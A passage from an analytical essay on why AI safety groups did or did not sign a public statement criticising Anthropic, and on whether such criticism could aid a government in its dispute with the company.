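Nobody named on the website at launch was listed as working for METR, Redwood Research or GovAI. Searches found no published objection to the statement from a safety researcher who had declined to sign it. Davidad's argument and the GovAI post suggest what such a person might say, but both appeared months before the statement.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reportedly gave a less flattering explanation, that some groups privately agreed with the statement but feared for their relationships or funding. He named no group and described no threat. Searches found neither his original post nor any group that confirmed or denied what he said.

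The claim is plausible, given how much money Anthropic's staff and founders may soon give away. *What just happened?*, a forum post about the alignment field, describes a similar reluctance, saying that researchers' openness to other approaches is often limited by a desire to stay within "existing networks of power, money, and ideological security". But the post doesn't discuss the statement, and its author is another critic of the field, not someone admitting to having stayed silent.

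Hendrycks also had an interest in believing the claim, because it let him treat every missing signature as a sign of hidden agreement. But a group that reviews Anthropic's models may avoid campaign statements about any company it assesses, and a researcher may accept the statement's first two sentences and reject the third. Advocates also disagreed about tactics. Eight days before the statement came out, the Center for AI Safety's own *AI Safety Newsletter* ran an item on how advocates "clash over strategy".

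Someone trusted by both sides could settle much of this with an anonymous survey asking the directors of safety groups whether they agreed with each sentence, whether the organisers had invited them to sign, and why they did or didn't sign. Until then, the claim gives a group a good reason to audit itself, but it is not evidence that any particular group is afraid. A draft log would be especially useful here, because a group that decided not to sign could record its reasons that day and later check whether they still looked convincing.

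### Does criticism arm a hostile government?

The statement came out while Anthropic's request for a rehearing at the D.C. Circuit was still pending. It said "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and was signed by Nobel laureates and by people who have worried about AI for decades, so it would have been very useful to a government lawyer trying to show that the Pentagon could not trust the company.

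The March newsletter and Mowshowitz's April post were fairly safe to publish, because they accused Anthropic of too little caution, the opposite of the Pentagon's complaint. Anthropic expects officials to attack it for caring too much about safety. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company's share prospectus warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views.

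The November statement was riskier because an official could repeat its phrases about amassing power and self-serving regulation verbatim. Those phrases describe Anthropic's motives, and an official who wants to punish the company can use bad motives to justify almost any penalty.

Government lawyers in California cited a leaked memo by Amodei against his own company, the clearest known case of the government using someone's words against Anthropic. None of the rulings and reports on the dispute discussed here shows an official quoting a safety group's criticism. Court filings and speeches were not searched systematically, so such a case may exist.

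Officials have criticised safety groups for the opposite reason. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and another prominent figure each suggested that some safety advocates were secretly serving themselves or billionaires, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025). The groups called this an attempt to intimidate them. A year later, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) described similar claims spreading online, that people who warn about AI are part of a paid campaign to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston, who runs a watchdog group and later signed the November statement, says these arguments had influenced several politicians and the White House.

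A group that criticised Anthropic in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum can answer that accusation by pointing to what it published, but one that has said nothing against the company for a year will struggle. Alexander's defence of the field also relies on experts who are independent of the companies and just as worried, so it becomes less persuasive the more safety groups look like Anthropic's supporters.

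A group that stays silent also loses the trust of its own side. Mowshowitz writes that people made major life decisions, including whether to support Anthropic, based on what they believed it had promised. An advocate who had repeated Hubinger's assurances to a young researcher choosing an employer would have owed that researcher a correction in February. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", but if others in that community say nothing, the public will reasonably assume that Anthropic speaks for them.

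In the evidence from 2026, damage from silence is easier to find than damage from criticism. Criticism could still help the government, and that danger is real enough to affect how a group writes. Unlike the Center for AI Safety's March newsletter, the November statement did not criticise the government's treatment of Anthropic. Adding a sentence that opposed the designation might have lost the statement a few signatures, but Anthropic's lawyers could then have quoted it too.
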